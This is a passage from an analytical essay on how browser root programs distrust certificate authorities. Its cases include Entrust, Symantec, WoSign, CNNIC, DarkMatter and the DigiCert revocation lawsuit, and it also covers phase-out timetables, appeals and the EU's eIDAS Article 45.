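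Entrust tried again with a second report. On 27 June, Dickson (2024) announced in *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates. He called the second report "superficially improved", but could find no real difference between its commitments and those that Entrust had failed to keep. He listed nine kinds of failing, with 36 references to specific examples. He wrote that some of the rule violations had been wilful and that Entrust's responses had followed the same pattern for more than six years. According to SSLMate's *Entrust Distrust More Disruptive Than Intended*, Google eventually set the cut-off at 11 November 2024, and Mozilla chose 30 November.

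Google gave much less detail when it distrusted Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. It announced the decision on 30 May 2025, with a cut-off of 31 July. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) lists a pattern of compliance failures, unmet commitments to improve and a lack of measurable progress as the grounds. Google did not name any incident, distinguish between the two CAs' records, or address anything either had said in its defence. Both CAs' incident reports are public, but outsiders have to guess which ones led to the decision.

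### Does the response matter more than the failure?

Comodo's survival suggests that reporting a failure promptly counts in a CA's favor. The false certificates it issued in 2011 were far more dangerous than a missing link, but it reported them quickly and was still a trusted CA five years later.

The SHA-1 ban allows a closer comparison. In February 2016 WorldPay, another payments company, needed eight SHA-1 certificates to keep old card terminals working. It applied for an exception, and after a public discussion the browser makers reluctantly let Symantec issue them. A few months later StartCom gave Tyro the same kind of certificate, backdating it and not asking anyone for permission. Both CAs used the same weak algorithm after the deadline, but only StartCom had this held against it. (Browsers later stopped trusting Symantec because of other failures.) The comparison is imperfect because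 Mozilla's complaints against StartCom went beyond the two certificates for Tyro.

How a CA responds to a failure can decide the outcome only if someone can establish how far the damage extends. Even a prompt confession would not have saved DigiNotar, because nobody could list all its false certificates.

It is also hard to know how many CAs have behaved like Entrust and remained trusted. Mozilla's count for early 2024 listed DigiCert and D-Trust with Entrust in a category that included late replies to reported problems and poor incident reports. Dickson cited Entrust's long record but did not compare it with other CAs' records. The length of that record may well have set Entrust apart, but readers cannot check this from his announcement.

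### Is "loss of confidence" too vague?

A CA cannot find out in advance how many late revocations Google will tolerate before Chrome stops trusting it. If Google then announces that its confidence has diminished, the CA has no specific charge to refute. Such a loose standard also leaves room for favouritism, because Google writes the policy, judges compliance with it and competes with the CAs it judges. Google runs its own CA, Google Trust Services, whose roots appear in Mozilla's *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)* (2026).

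Defenders of the standard reply that CAs would treat a fixed limit as an allowance. If a root program removed any CA that revoked late five times in a year, a CA could safely plan to do so four times, and it would have a commercial reason to, because revocation annoys customers. In a 2018 passage quoted in *Mozilla Entrust Issues*, Ryan Sleevi, one of the four people who signed Mozilla's WoSign investigation, wrote that customers prefer a CA that never revokes their certificates. He argued that the CAs that do the most harm therefore tend to become the most popular, and the rest come under pressure to copy them.

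WoSign's record supports this reply. Browsers applied a fixed rule to block SHA-1 certificates automatically, and WoSign got round it by backdating certificates. In early 2015 WoSign also let applicants prove control of a website through any network port, including ports that an ordinary user of a shared computer can open. A researcher obtained a certificate for a university this way. The Baseline Requirements did not then forbid the method, although Mozilla thought that anyone with basic security knowledge should have avoided it. A root program that could act only on listed offences would have had to overlook the practice.

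Fixed rules work for things that a root program can measure. Google is phasing out roots with keys more than 15 years old, and it set a cut-off for Firmaprofesional's root because of what the root's intermediates were for. Neither rule requires anyone to assess a CA's honesty. But root programs need some discretion to decide whether to believe a CA's next promise, because they can't settle that by counting late reports.

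Whoever decides to revoke trust can still do so openly. Entrust received a list of its failures and had two opportunities to respond, and the decision to remove it included references that anyone could follow. Google's announcement about Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock was much less open. Anyone who revokes trust because of a pattern should identify the incidents that make up the pattern, so that the accused can contest them and others can judge whether the decision was fair.

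## Setting a timetable when many sites depend on the accused

A root program that decides to distrust a CA has to choose when the distrust takes effect. This was fairly easy with TrustCor, because few domains depended on it. It was much harder with Symantec, an American security company that had bought several of the web's oldest CAs. Symantec sold certificates under its own name and as VeriSign, Thawte, GeoTrust and RapidSSL, and in January 2015 it accounted for more than 30% of all valid certificates. If browser makers had removed it overnight, customers of banks, shops and government offices around the world would have seen warning pages. Google first proposed action in March 2017 and completed the distrust in Chrome 19 months later.

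### Test certificates and careless partners

In 2015, Google found certificates in the Certificate Transparency (CT) logs that Symantec's own staff had issued for other people's domains while testing their systems. Symantec first reported 23 of these, covering five organisations. Google then found more in the logs with "a few minutes of work". Symantec looked again, and on 12 October it announced another 164 certificates across 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that had never been registered.

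Google was concerned that Symantec had audited itself and still got the count wrong, so it required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016. That date later mattered because outsiders could inspect the certificates issued after it but only some of the earlier ones. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* dates the testing back to 2009 and notes that Symantec dismissed three employees and that certificates for unregistered domains were not against the rules until April 2014.

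On 19 January 2017, a post on Mozilla's public security list reported a new batch of faulty certificates. They came from CrossCert, a Korean company and one of four partners that Symantec allowed to check applicants and issue certificates in its name. Some covered domains that CrossCert had not checked, and others had typing errors in the domain or the word "test" in place of the customer's details. CrossCert's employees had overridden warnings in Symantec's system, and Symantec had no process for reviewing the overrides.

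Symantec said it had supervised its partners mainly through their audits. Mozilla found that one partner, CrossCert, had narrowed the scope of its audit to save money, which Symantec did not notice until 2017. Another, Certsuperior, let badly trained staff issue certificates and had used an unlicensed auditor before 2016. A third, Certisur, seems never to have had an audit against the Baseline Requirements. But Mozilla called Symantec's reaction "swift and comprehensive" because Symantec shut down the whole partner program. Mozilla also dropped two other accusations for lack of evidence.

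### 127 certificates or 30,000?

Google's proposal of 23 March 2017 stated that the number of misissued certificates had grown from an initial 127 to at least 30,000. In a public statement the next day, Symantec called Google's claims "exaggerated and misleading". It said that the true number was 127, that these certificates had harmed no consumers, and that Google had singled it out although every major CA had misissued certificates. *Symantec deserves a certificate for shouting about Google*, a critique of the statement's prose, reproduces it in full.

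The two companies were counting different things. Investigators had confirmed 127 cases at CrossCert. According to Mozilla, CrossCert had issued more than 10,000 certificates and the other partners more than 20,000, which together give Google's figure. Google went too far in describing all of these as misissued, since nobody had shown that they were all faulty. But there was no way to confirm that they were sound, because CrossCert's records of its telephone checks were incomplete and Symantec was reviewing the other partners' certificates from the partners' own logs. The larger number was more useful for setting a timetable. Browsers also couldn't block only the partners' certificates, because nothing in the certificates showed that a partner had issued them.

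The companies also measured Symantec's size differently. Google's 30% figure was Symantec's share of valid certificates, which had fallen somewhat by 2017. Google also cited Firefox data in which Symantec's certificates accounted for 42% of certificate checks, but warned that busy sites inflated this figure. Symantec claimed to secure more than 80% of the world's e-commerce transactions. Measures that gave more weight to large commercial sites made acting against Symantec look more dangerous.

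### Bargaining over the dates

Google's first plan, which Ryan Sleevi presented for the Chrome team, would have let Symantec keep issuing certificates that Chrome accepted. Chrome would limit the total lifetime of the Symantec certificates it accepted, lowering the limit over successive releases from 33 months to nine. New certificates could last nine months at most. For at least a year, Chrome would also stop displaying the verified company names in Symantec's extended-validation certificates.

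Site owners found this confusing. One developer pointed out that the plan was gradual only from Google's point of view, since any given site would break on the day of one particular release. He suggested a series of increasingly serious warnings instead. Sleevi replied that the team had considered this, but that browsers would meanwhile keep sending private information, such as login cookies, over connections that might not be safe.

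Symantec made a counterproposal in April after consulting its largest customers, who said public websites were only a fraction of what depended on its roots. Some devices and phone apps accepted only particular Symantec certificates, so replacing a certificate meant rewriting the software. Several customers expected the planning alone to take months or years, because nobody had a record of every system involved. Symantec offered more audits, optional three-month certificates and a new check of each domain after nine months, but wanted browsers to keep trusting its existing certificates. Outsiders could not easily test these claims, since Symantec said many of the customers were not allowed to comment publicly. Sleevi (2017), in *Google's past discussions with Symantec*, responded by pointing to the "grave and serious security issues" that Symantec had caused.

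In *Google Plan for Symantec posted*, Markham (2017) circulated Google's revised plan to Mozilla's list in May. The plan dropped the shrinking ceiling and the penalty on extended validation. Instead, Symantec would have to hand over the checking and issuing of certificates to other CAs until it had built a new system. Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla would have preferred Symantec to do the work itself under closer audit, because its most serious failures had involved outside partners. However, Google's conditions for the outside CAs were much stricter than Symantec's had been for its partners. Each CA needed roots that Google's own systems had trusted for at least two years, and it had to accept full responsibility for any misissuance.

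The parties then argued about dates.

| Proposal | Certificates issued before June 2016 | Later certificates from Symantec's old systems |
|---|---|---|
| Google, May 2017 | Rejected in two steps, on 31 August 2017 and 18 January 2018 | No date |
| Symantec, July 2017 | 1 May 2018, or preferably 1 February 2019 | No date |
| Mozilla, July 2017 | 1 December 2017 | 1 November 2018 |
| Google's final plan, 27 July 2017 | 17 April 2018 | 23 October 2018 |

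In *Symantec Update on SubCA Proposal*, Medin (2017) wrote for Symantec that even the May 2018 date would force customers to replace more than 234,000 certificates early. Eric Mill, a regular participant in the discussion, replied that waiting until February 2019 was close to doing nothing, because almost all the certificates would have expired by then.

Mozilla's Gervase Markham proposed dividing Symantec's certificates by whether they were issued before or after 1 June 2016. The newer ones were in the public logs, so Mozilla knew what it would be trusting and could wait to distrust them. The older ones were more dangerous, but their owners could quickly replace them with nearly identical certificates from the same Symantec roots. Symantec disliked the plan because those customers would have to replace their certificates twice.

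Google kept the split but chose a later first date. *Final Decision by Google on Symantec* (Markham, 2017) relays a message in which Darin Fisher of the Chrome team explained that a release in October 2017 would give site owners too little notice, and that the next three releases came too close to the end of the year, when many companies forbid changes to their systems. Alex Gaynor of Mozilla objected that a company with a December freeze could install a new certificate before December, and that a CA should not benefit from dragging out the process. But Chrome's users would remain exposed until April whatever Mozilla did, and if Firefox acted sooner, Mozilla would have to explain for months why some sites worked only in Chrome. On 1 August Mozilla agreed to match Google's dates, although Markham made clear that he would have preferred earlier ones.

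### The sale to DigiCert and the deadlines of 2018

Symantec never built its new system. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) records that Symantec chose DigiCert, a rival CA, to issue certificates in the meantime, and then announced that it would sell DigiCert its whole certificate business. Mozilla had already warned that a change of ownership would not reopen the timetable, and the sale did not. DigiCert was due to take over issuance by 1 December 2017 and offered Symantec's customers free replacement certificates.

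Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes how Chrome then withdrew trust over three releases. Chrome 65 rejected certificates that Symantec's old systems issued after 1 December 2017. Chrome 66, in April 2018, rejected those issued before June 2016. Chrome 70, in October, rejected the rest.

The April stage went well. In early March, Mozilla found that making the same change in Firefox 60 would break roughly 1% of websites. Just before that version's release on 9 May, the figure had fallen below 0.15%.

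The final stage affected far more sites. In mid-2018, 3.5% of the million most popular websites still had certificates that Firefox 63 was due to reject in October. Mozilla expected the number to fall quickly again. On 11 September, *Majority of Companies Prepared for Upcoming Chrome 70 Distrust* (Rowley, 2018) gave DigiCert's own estimate of 1–2%. A month later, Mozilla's *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust* (2018) reported that the figure was still "well over 1%", and Mozilla postponed the change to Firefox 64. Mozilla acknowledged that the delay carried a security risk, but judged that breaking so many sites would be worse for its users. Firefox Nightly, a test version with tens of thousands of users, had been rejecting the certificates since August and continued to do so.

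Google began rejecting the certificates in Chrome 70, as planned, but at first for only a small percentage of users. It extended the change to everyone over several weeks.

Both browsers also made an exception for a few intermediates that other companies ran independently under Symantec's roots. According to Mozilla, only Google and Apple still had such intermediates by April 2017. The exception made sense because these companies did not rely on Symantec's staff or partners to issue their certificates. Still, Google was deciding how to treat a CA that some of its own certificates depended on.

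### Was Symantec too big to distrust?

Browsers eventually stopped trusting Symantec, but its size gave it more time than WoSign had. Mozilla's cut-off for new WoSign certificates came eight days after Wilson announced her decision. Symantec could keep issuing certificates from its old systems for four months after Google's final plan, and those certificates worked in Chrome until October 2018, almost 15 months after the plan.

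Some people on Mozilla's mailing list thought this timetable was far too generous. David Ross pointed out that browser makers had cut off DigiNotar abruptly and "The world did not end." Jakob Bohm answered that DigiNotar had mainly served one country. Bohm had the stronger argument, since even DigiNotar's removal alarmed the Dutch government so much that it asked Microsoft for a delay.

More worryingly, a large CA might make its own removal look more dangerous than it is. In July 2017 Symantec urged customers to replace their older certificates by 8 August to avoid trouble in Chrome. Under Google's proposal at the time, Chrome would not have rejected any existing certificate until 31 August, or most of the older ones until January. Mill suspected that Symantec had alarmed its customers on purpose to strengthen its bargaining position, though he acknowledged that it might have been disorganised.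 Medin's colleague Rick Andrews said the message was meant to calm customers who were already asking what to do.

However, the long negotiation did not get Symantec a milder outcome. The March plan would have let it keep issuing certificates from its own systems, with shorter lifetimes, but the July plan required it to stop. Symantec still had a customer base that it could sell. The sale probably made the phase-out easier for everyone, because customers could get free replacements from the company that took over their accounts, but a root program can't count on a distrusted authority finding a buyer.

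### The distrust-after date

Browser makers now usually phase out a CA more gently, by setting a distrust-after date. Certificates issued before that date stay trusted until they expire, so no site breaks on the day itself. A site owner has to switch to another CA only when the current certificate is due for renewal.

A distrust-after date would have worked badly for Symantec because it would have left existing certificates trusted until they expired, and the oldest were the most suspect. Many certificates in 2017 lasted up to 39 months, and some of Symantec's older ones had been issued for as long as 60. Wilson said in May that she did not want to wait three years before Mozilla could stop trusting the old systems.

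The method also needs a reliable way of telling when a CA issued a certificate. Mozilla's cut-off for WoSign used the start date written in the certificate, which a CA can backdate, as WoSign had already done. (Mozilla could threaten a harsher penalty, but it first had to catch the CA.)

Chrome now uses the signed certificate timestamp (SCT) instead. When Google distrusted Entrust in 2024, Dickson said Chrome would reject certificates whose earliest SCT was later than the cut-off. The Chrome Root Program used the same rule for the CAs it distrusted in 2025. A CA would now need a log operator's help to backdate a certificate, but one dishonest operator might be enough because Chrome looks at the earliest SCT. The CA might even run a CT log itself, as Symantec did. The operator would run a considerable risk of being caught, because anyone who had saved the log's root in the weeks between the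 false timestamp and the certificate's actual issuance could prove that the certificate was missing.

How long the old certificates survive depends on the maximum lifetime that the rules allow. Suppose that a root program sets its cut-off at 5 December 2026, and that a customer gets a certificate on that day with the longest permitted life:

| Maximum lifetime | Last accepted certificate expires |
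|---|---|
| 39 months (the limit in early 2017) | 5 March 2030 |
| 398 days (the limit until March 2026) | 7 January 2028 |
| 200 days (the current limit) | 23 June 2027 |
| 47 days (the limit from 2029) | 21 January 2027 |

The current 200-day limit determines when the last trusted certificates would expire after a real cut-off on that date. Some 398-day certificates issued before March 2026 are still in use, but the last will expire in April 2027, before the newest 200-day ones. Once certificates last only 47 days, all those a CA issued before a distrust-after date would expire within seven weeks of it, faster than any timetable Google, Mozilla and Symantec discussed in July 2017.

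During this period the browser still relies on a CA it has decided to distrust. The CA must keep its keys safe and revoke certificates when something goes wrong, although it has much less to lose than before. Google responds to this problem by keeping a further penalty available. Dickson warned that if Entrust stopped following Chrome's policy before its roots were removed, Google might remove them sooner.

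### Weighing harm against breakage

The choice between immediate removal and a phase-out can be written as a sum. If a root program waits T days before it rejects a CA's certificates, the expected cost is

h × T + c × N(T)

Here h is the expected harm per day of continuing to trust the CA, which is the chance of an attack that day multiplied by the harm it would do. N(T) is the number of sites that haven't switched after T days, and c is the harm done by breaking one of them. Waiting another day makes sense as long as it prevents more harm from broken sites than it risks from an attack.

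These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose 100,000 sites depend on a CA, and half of those still using it switch to another every 60 days. Each broken site costs $1,000, and a successful attack would do $500 million of damage. If the CA is merely careless, the chance of an attack is 0.01% a day, so h is $50,000 a day. If an intruder controls the CA, the chance is 10% a day, so h is $50 million a day.

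| Days until removal | Cost of breakage | Total for a careless CA | Total for a hacked CA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 120 | $25 million | $31 million | $6.0 billion |
| 270 | $4.4 million | $17.9 million | $13.5 billion |
| 450 | $0.6 million | $23.1 million | $22.5 billion |

The best time to revoke trust in the careless CA is after about nine months, but for the hacked one, even a day's delay does more harm than it prevents. This is roughly why browsers gave DigiNotar days and Symantec more than a year, although nobody at the time could have estimated h reliably for either.

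The sum leaves out how site owners respond to deadlines. Many wait until the deadline is close to switch, and the number of sites at risk from Firefox 60 fell by more than 85% in the two months before its release. A later date may therefore just delay the rush, and a root program that postpones its deadline teaches site owners to ignore the next one. Mozilla's delay in 2018 probably had a little of this effect, though Chrome's refusal to postpone must have limited it.

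Breakage can also cause security problems. Google noted in its proposal that people who see many certificate errors learn to click past them, which leaves them less protected against a real attack. Security alone is therefore a reason to avoid breaking thousands of sites at once.

It also matters who is harmed. A shop whose site breaks loses a day's sales and can fix the problem with a free certificate, but the Iranians whose email DigiNotar's intruder exposed could not undo the harm. Adding the two harms together treats them as interchangeable, which Ross objected to when he argued that the browser makers should put users ahead of Symantec and its customers. His objection is a good reason to set h high, but it doesn't show that breakage should count for nothing, because users also suffer when they can't reach their bank.

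Markham's split did more to resolve the conflict than any single date could have. Symantec's certificates differed in expected harm per day, so they didn't all need the same deadline. Chrome first refused new certificates from the old systems, then old certificates that nobody could fully inspect, and finally those on public record. When many people depend on the accused, whoever revokes trust can follow the same order and give the longest deadline to whatever outsiders can check in the meantime.

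## Handling objections, lawsuits and government pressure

Symantec resisted its removal by bargaining over dates, while others have tried to stop a revocation altogether. A distrusted CA can protest publicly or appeal to the root program, a customer can sue, and a government can change the law. Only legislation has limited what browser makers may do. Protests and appeals have achieved almost nothing, and the best-known lawsuit delayed a revocation by a few days.

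### CNNIC's protest

On 20 March 2015, Google learned of false certificates for several of its domains. *Maintaining digital certificate security* (Langley, 2015) traced them to MCS Holdings, an Egyptian company that held an intermediate certificate from CNNIC, which runs China's national domain registry. MCS had agreed to issue certificates only for domains it had registered. Instead, it put the intermediate's private key into a proxy, a device that intercepts encrypted traffic by impersonating the websites people visit. Some companies monitor their staff with such proxies, which normally work only on computers configured to trust them, but this one could have impersonated websites to almost any browser.

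Google blocked the intermediate at once, and on 1 April it announced that Chrome would stop trusting CNNIC's roots. Neither Google nor CNNIC believed that anyone had used the certificates outside MCS's test network. CNNIC called the decision "unacceptable and unintelligible", according to Virus Bulletin's *Google 'suspends' CNNIC from Chrome's certificate store* (2015), but Google did not reverse it.

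CNNIC's customers fared better because Google published a list of CNNIC's existing certificates and continued to accept them for a limited time. Google announced this exception along with the distrust, so it was not a concession, but it weakened the case for protesting by protecting customers who had done nothing wrong. A published list also stops a CA from getting new certificates accepted by backdating them, because the CA can't add them to the list. The method suits a CA with few certificates, because every copy of the browser needs the list.

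### DarkMatter's appeal

DarkMatter, a security company in the United Arab Emirates, asked Mozilla in December 2017 to accept four new roots. It already issued trusted certificates through six intermediates. The Intercept and Reuters reported, citing people who knew the company's work, that DarkMatter broke into phones and computers for surveillance. The digital-rights group EFF warned that a trusted root could let such a company decrypt any web traffic it intercepted. DarkMatter denied the reports, and nobody found a misused certificate.

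In July 2019 Wayne Thayer, who then ran Mozilla's CA certificates module, recommended refusing DarkMatter's new roots and blocking its existing intermediates. Kathleen Wilson agreed. DarkMatter appealed to the Mozilla Foundation's board on six grounds, but under Mozilla's rules the appeal went to the committee of Firefox's technical leadership. *Top Level Module Committee Response to Dark Matter Root Inclusion Request Appeal* (Rescorla, 2020) is the committee's published answer.

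DarkMatter's first complaint was about conflicts of interest. Thayer worked for the Mozilla Corporation, which got 93–94% of its revenue from search engine companies. The largest of these also ran root stores and, DarkMatter argued, stood to gain from keeping a new CA out. Other participants in the discussion worked for rival CAs. The committee found the link to Thayer "tenuous at best", because the market already had many CAs, including a free one, and Google had little reason to fear another. It added that the participants did not need to declare their interests, since they only supplied information and Thayer made the decision. This second answer is weaker, because someone who relies on other people's information has good reason to ask what they stand to gain.

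DarkMatter also accused Thayer of bias, because he had opened the discussion by mentioning CAs that issued certificates for interception. The committee pointed out that he had openly acknowledged having no direct evidence of misuse, and said that the discussion was meant to inform him and that he was not there as "an impartial arbiter". The committee described Mozilla's process accurately but also conceded much of the complaint, because Thayer both set out the case against DarkMatter and decided it.

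DarkMatter had passed two years of WebTrust audits, which the committee called "a floor, not a ceiling". The company argued that its certificate business was legally separate from its security business, and that Google and Sectigo also had complicated ownership. The committee replied that one man controlled both businesses, so Thayer could reasonably doubt that they were independent in practice. The committee declined to consider the sixth ground, which alleged breaches of competition law.

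The committee asked whether Thayer's decision was reasonable, not whether it would have decided the same way. Courts often defer to specialists like this, but the committee, unlike a court, belonged to the organisation whose decision it was reviewing. The committee denied the appeal in February 2020. Thayer's decision allowed the company to stay in business only by selling certificates under another CA that would check the domains and hold the keys.

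### Alegeus's lawsuit

In July 2024 DigiCert discovered a mistake in how it checked who controlled a domain. One method requires the customer to add a random value to the domain's records, and DigiCert had omitted the underscore that should come before it. The mistake might have let someone obtain a certificate for a domain they did not control, so the Baseline Requirements gave DigiCert 24 hours to revoke every affected certificate. There were 83,267 of them, belonging to 6,807 customers, according to *DigiCert*, an article on the German news site heise.

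One customer, Alegeus Technologies, runs a payment platform for American health benefits. It sued DigiCert in Utah for breach of contract and asked for a temporary restraining order, a short-term ban that lasts until a court can examine the matter properly. *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024) explains that Alegeus had to coordinate the replacement with hundreds of clients, and that its contracts generally promised them much more than a day's notice. Alegeus told the court that millions of people could lose access to their healthcare accounts, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025). It also argued that a week's delay would not hurt DigiCert, which had caused the problem.

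The order came about three and a half hours before the deadline. Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert*, the company's incident report, gives the times, all in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 July, 22:36 | DigiCert tells customers it will revoke within 24 hours |
| 30 July, 02:10–12:56 | DigiCert discusses risks to critical infrastructure with root programs and customers |
| 30 July, 11:33 | DigiCert learns that a customer has asked for an order |
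| 30 July, 19:01 | The court forbids the revocation |
| 30 July, 19:52 | DigiCert decides to allow delays of up to 120 hours |
| 1 August | DigiCert gives all customers until 3 August |
| 3 August, 20:47 | DigiCert finishes revoking the 83,267 certificates |

DigiCert later said that the order had covered just one certificate. It is hard to know how much the order contributed to the delay for the rest, because DigiCert was already discussing the risks with root programs and reported that other customers had also started legal action. At first it offered extra time only to customers in exceptional circumstances, who had to apply by email. So many applied that its staff could not pick out the urgent cases, and they gave everyone the longer deadline. DigiCert acknowledged that an exception for one customer had encouraged many more to ask.

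Alegeus and DigiCert told the court on 1 August that they had reached a preliminary agreement, and their settlement meant that no court ruled on the contract. A judge who grants a temporary order decides only that the claim is likely to succeed, though heise worried that the court had treated a revocation as a breach of contract and that other customers could cite this as a precedent. The claim also had a serious weakness, because the Baseline Requirements oblige customers to accept that a CA may revoke immediately when the rules demand it, and DigiCert confirmed that Alegeus had agreed to such terms. Alegeus relied on a master agreement that did not mention revocation, and the court did not receive all the contract documents.

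If each customer could argue its case in court before its certificates were revoked, a CA would never complete a large revocation on time. A reader of *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* asked what harm a delay could do in Alegeus's case, since the company had shown by suing that it authorised its own certificates. The answer is probably very little, but thousands of customers could have made a similar plea, and DigiCert had already found that it couldn't assess them all in a day.

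The CA/Browser Forum's *Minutes of the F2F 64 Meeting in Tokyo, Japan* (2025) records a March 2025 discussion among CA representatives about what to do next time. Brian Holland, general counsel of the rival CA Sectigo, advised that a CA has to obey a valid order even if the judge should not have granted it. He proposed requiring CAs to ask the court to lift such orders. This would take at least two days in an American federal court, too long to meet a 24-hour deadline, but it could leave a ruling for other judges to consult. On Bugzilla, Sectigo also urged DigiCert to ban customers who sue to block a revocation. DigiCert doubted that it could restrict anyone's right to use the courts, and it was right to be wary, because such a ban would also deter customers with a good case.

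Tim Callan, Sectigo's chief compliance officer, had repeatedly asked on Bugzilla how DigiCert had contested the order. In November 2024, DigiCert's lawyers wrote to Sectigo to demand that he stop making statements they considered false. They also raised the possibility of a lawsuit. Three months later, Holland published the letter in *DigiCert*, a separate Bugzilla record. Mozilla warned that such actions were "deeply damaging", and Google called intimidation unacceptable. DigiCert first defended the letter, then said it regretted sending it. It promised not to threaten forum members over their comments again, barring exceptional circumstances.

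One participant replied that he was still reluctant to comment despite this exception, because he could not afford to answer even a baseless legal threat. Root programs learn much of what they know about CAs from outsiders' questions, so a CA that frightens critics into silence can weaken the evidence against it without winning a lawsuit.

### Europe's Article 45

The European Union went further in April 2024, when it revised eIDAS, its law on electronic identification and signatures. The revised law requires browser makers to recognise qualified website authentication certificates (QWACs), which identify the person or company behind a website. EU countries publish lists of the providers that may issue them. EU law created QWACs in 2014, but browser makers declined to recognise them voluntarily, so the European Commission proposed to make recognition compulsory.

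Article 45 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* (2024) requires browsers to recognise any qualified website authentication certificate (QWAC) that meets the EU's requirements and to display the owner's identity in a user-friendly way. Nobody may add other mandatory requirements for these certificates. Small browser makers have a five-year grace period.

Article 45a lets a browser maker take precautionary measures against a certificate or set of certificates, but only if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or a loss of integrity. It must then explain the measures in writing to the Commission, the national supervisor, the certificate's owner and the CA that issued it. The supervisor investigates, and if it decides that the certificate should keep its qualified status, it must ask the browser maker to end the measures.

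These conditions would probably have allowed action against DigiNotar, which hackers had plainly breached. TrustCor would have been much harder to remove, because nobody had found a false certificate issued by it. Entrust's long record of broken promises doesn't obviously meet the conditions either. Article 45a covers security emergencies, whereas root programs have often removed a CA because they no longer believed what it told them.

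Many security experts opposed the law. OpenSSF (2023), which works on open-source software security, co-signed an industry statement warning that the law would probably weaken security across the internet. The greatest fear was that a government could get false certificates from a CA it supervised and use them to read people's traffic, while browser makers would be unable to remove the CA. epicenter.works' *eIDAS Article 45 Recommendations* argues that this threat is realistic because at least two countries have already attempted such interception. The EU and browser makers can also disagree about which CAs to trust. According to *eIDAS 2.0, QWACs And The Security Of The Web*, the EU's trusted list still included the French CA Certinomis after Mozilla had distrusted it.

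The Commission argued that people should be able to find out who runs a website, and that a certificate with legal backing gives them better assurance. The European Signature Dialog (2023), which represents European trust-service providers, added that browser makers were imposing their own preferences and ignoring the EU's digital sovereignty. The law's preamble also addresses the fear of interception by stating that browser makers remain free to secure connections and authenticate domains with whatever technology they consider most appropriate, and that they have to accept a QWAC only as proof of who owns the site.

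This answer works if browsers keep identifying a site's owner separate from securing the connection, and they seem to be doing so. Chromium's *Populate EUTL in TrustStoreChrome* records that Chrome uses the EU's lists as its trust store for QWAC issuers. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) announced support for QWACs from Firefox 153. A browser with separate lists can accept a CA's identification of a site's owner and still refuse to let that CA secure the connection. If regulators accept this arrangement, most of the danger of interception disappears.

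But the text leaves room for argument. In October 2025 the German industry association Bitkom (2025) was still asking the Commission to state clearly that QWAC issuers need not belong to a browser's root program. *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (Dikshit et al., 2025) found that many arguments on both sides depended on implementation choices that nobody had yet made. The technical standards reproduced in *eIDAS* apply from 6 January 2027, so the first serious dispute over Article 45a is probably still to come.

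### Can a distrusted CA return?

Root programs usually let a distrusted CA reapply. Google invited CNNIC to do so once it had better controls and logged all its certificates publicly. WoSign needed new roots and new audits. After meeting such conditions, a CA still has to apply much as a newcomer would. At Mozilla, the CA supplies information, staff verify that information and review the CA's policies, the public discusses the application, and Mozilla decides.

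This takes a long time. Mozilla listed 29 requests in June 2025 and 30 in March 2026, with one in public discussion each time (Mozilla, 2025, 2026). DarkMatter waited 18 months to be refused. Google's test of value is another obstacle, because a CA that browsers have rejected for two years will have few certificates left in use.

There is no well-documented case of a distrusted CA regaining its place, not even CNNIC, which Google invited to reapply. DigiNotar went bankrupt and Symantec sold its certificate business, so neither could reapply. For a company that sells website certificates, distrust is therefore close to permanent, even if the announcement allows it to reapply.

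### Should browser makers have this power?

A decision that can end a company's business should normally be open to independent appeal. DarkMatter could appeal only to another part of Mozilla, and Google and Microsoft also make the final decision themselves. Conflicts of interest make this worse, because Google and Microsoft each run a CA as well as a root program. Microsoft reported on Bugzilla that its own CA had failed to revoke faulty certificates within the required five days. A commenter asked whether Microsoft expected its CA to stay trusted when Entrust's removal had begun with a similar failure.

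Individual staff also face suspicion. One commenter demanded that Mozilla's Ben Wilson step aside from matters involving DigiCert because of his long history with the company. The commenter offered no evidence of favouritism, and others defended Wilson, but Mozilla had no outside reviewer to settle the question.

Defenders reply that no single company controls the web's trust, because four root programs decide separately. That separation does prevent one careless program from making everyone trust a bad CA, but it also gives each program a veto, which is the power that CAs complain about. Educated Guesswork explains that a CA in practice needs all four programs to accept it, because site owners won't buy a certificate that fails in a major browser.

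The public record is a better defence. DarkMatter could read the committee's answer to each of the five grounds it considered, and anyone can check DigiCert's timetable. But openness also has drawbacks. At the Tokyo meeting, Trevoli Ponds-White of Amazon complained that five to eight anonymous commenters were driving much of the policy. Wilson said he first asks whether a comment makes sense and treats its author's identity as secondary. That is sensible when the comment points to a faulty certificate that anyone can inspect, but it works less well for opinions about a CA's character, which a rival may have posted under a made-up name.

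The best argument for the browser makers is that nobody has a right to be trusted. A browser acts for its user, and people may choose one that rejects a particular CA's certificates. iPhone users have less choice, because Apple's policies prevent Chrome from using its own root store there, according to Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Even so, forcing browsers to trust a CA would expose users to a risk that their browser's maker had judged unacceptable. This justifies the power to refuse, but it doesn't show that browser makers use it fairly.

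An independent review could test that without leaving users exposed, if the distrust stayed in force during the review. Article 45a comes close, since it allows a browser maker to act first and has a public body investigate afterwards. But that body considers only a narrow question, and it may be the same body that approved the CA. The Dutch regulator took DigiNotar off its register 16 days after browser makers announced their blocks. Whoever revokes trust should be able to act at once, and someone independent of both sides should then check whether the decision was fair.

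## Making a revocation take effect everywhere

Revoking a certificate protects nobody until the revocation reaches the programs that accept the certificate. The signature on a revoked certificate is still mathematically valid, so a program that hasn't received the revocation will keep accepting the certificate until it expires.

In October 2026 a researcher showed that eight private keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian CA, were so weak that anyone could work them out. Mozilla protected Firefox users within three hours of receiving the report, but some other devices may keep accepting forged certificates made with those keys until 2040. The difference depends on how each program learns about revocations.

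### Asking the CA

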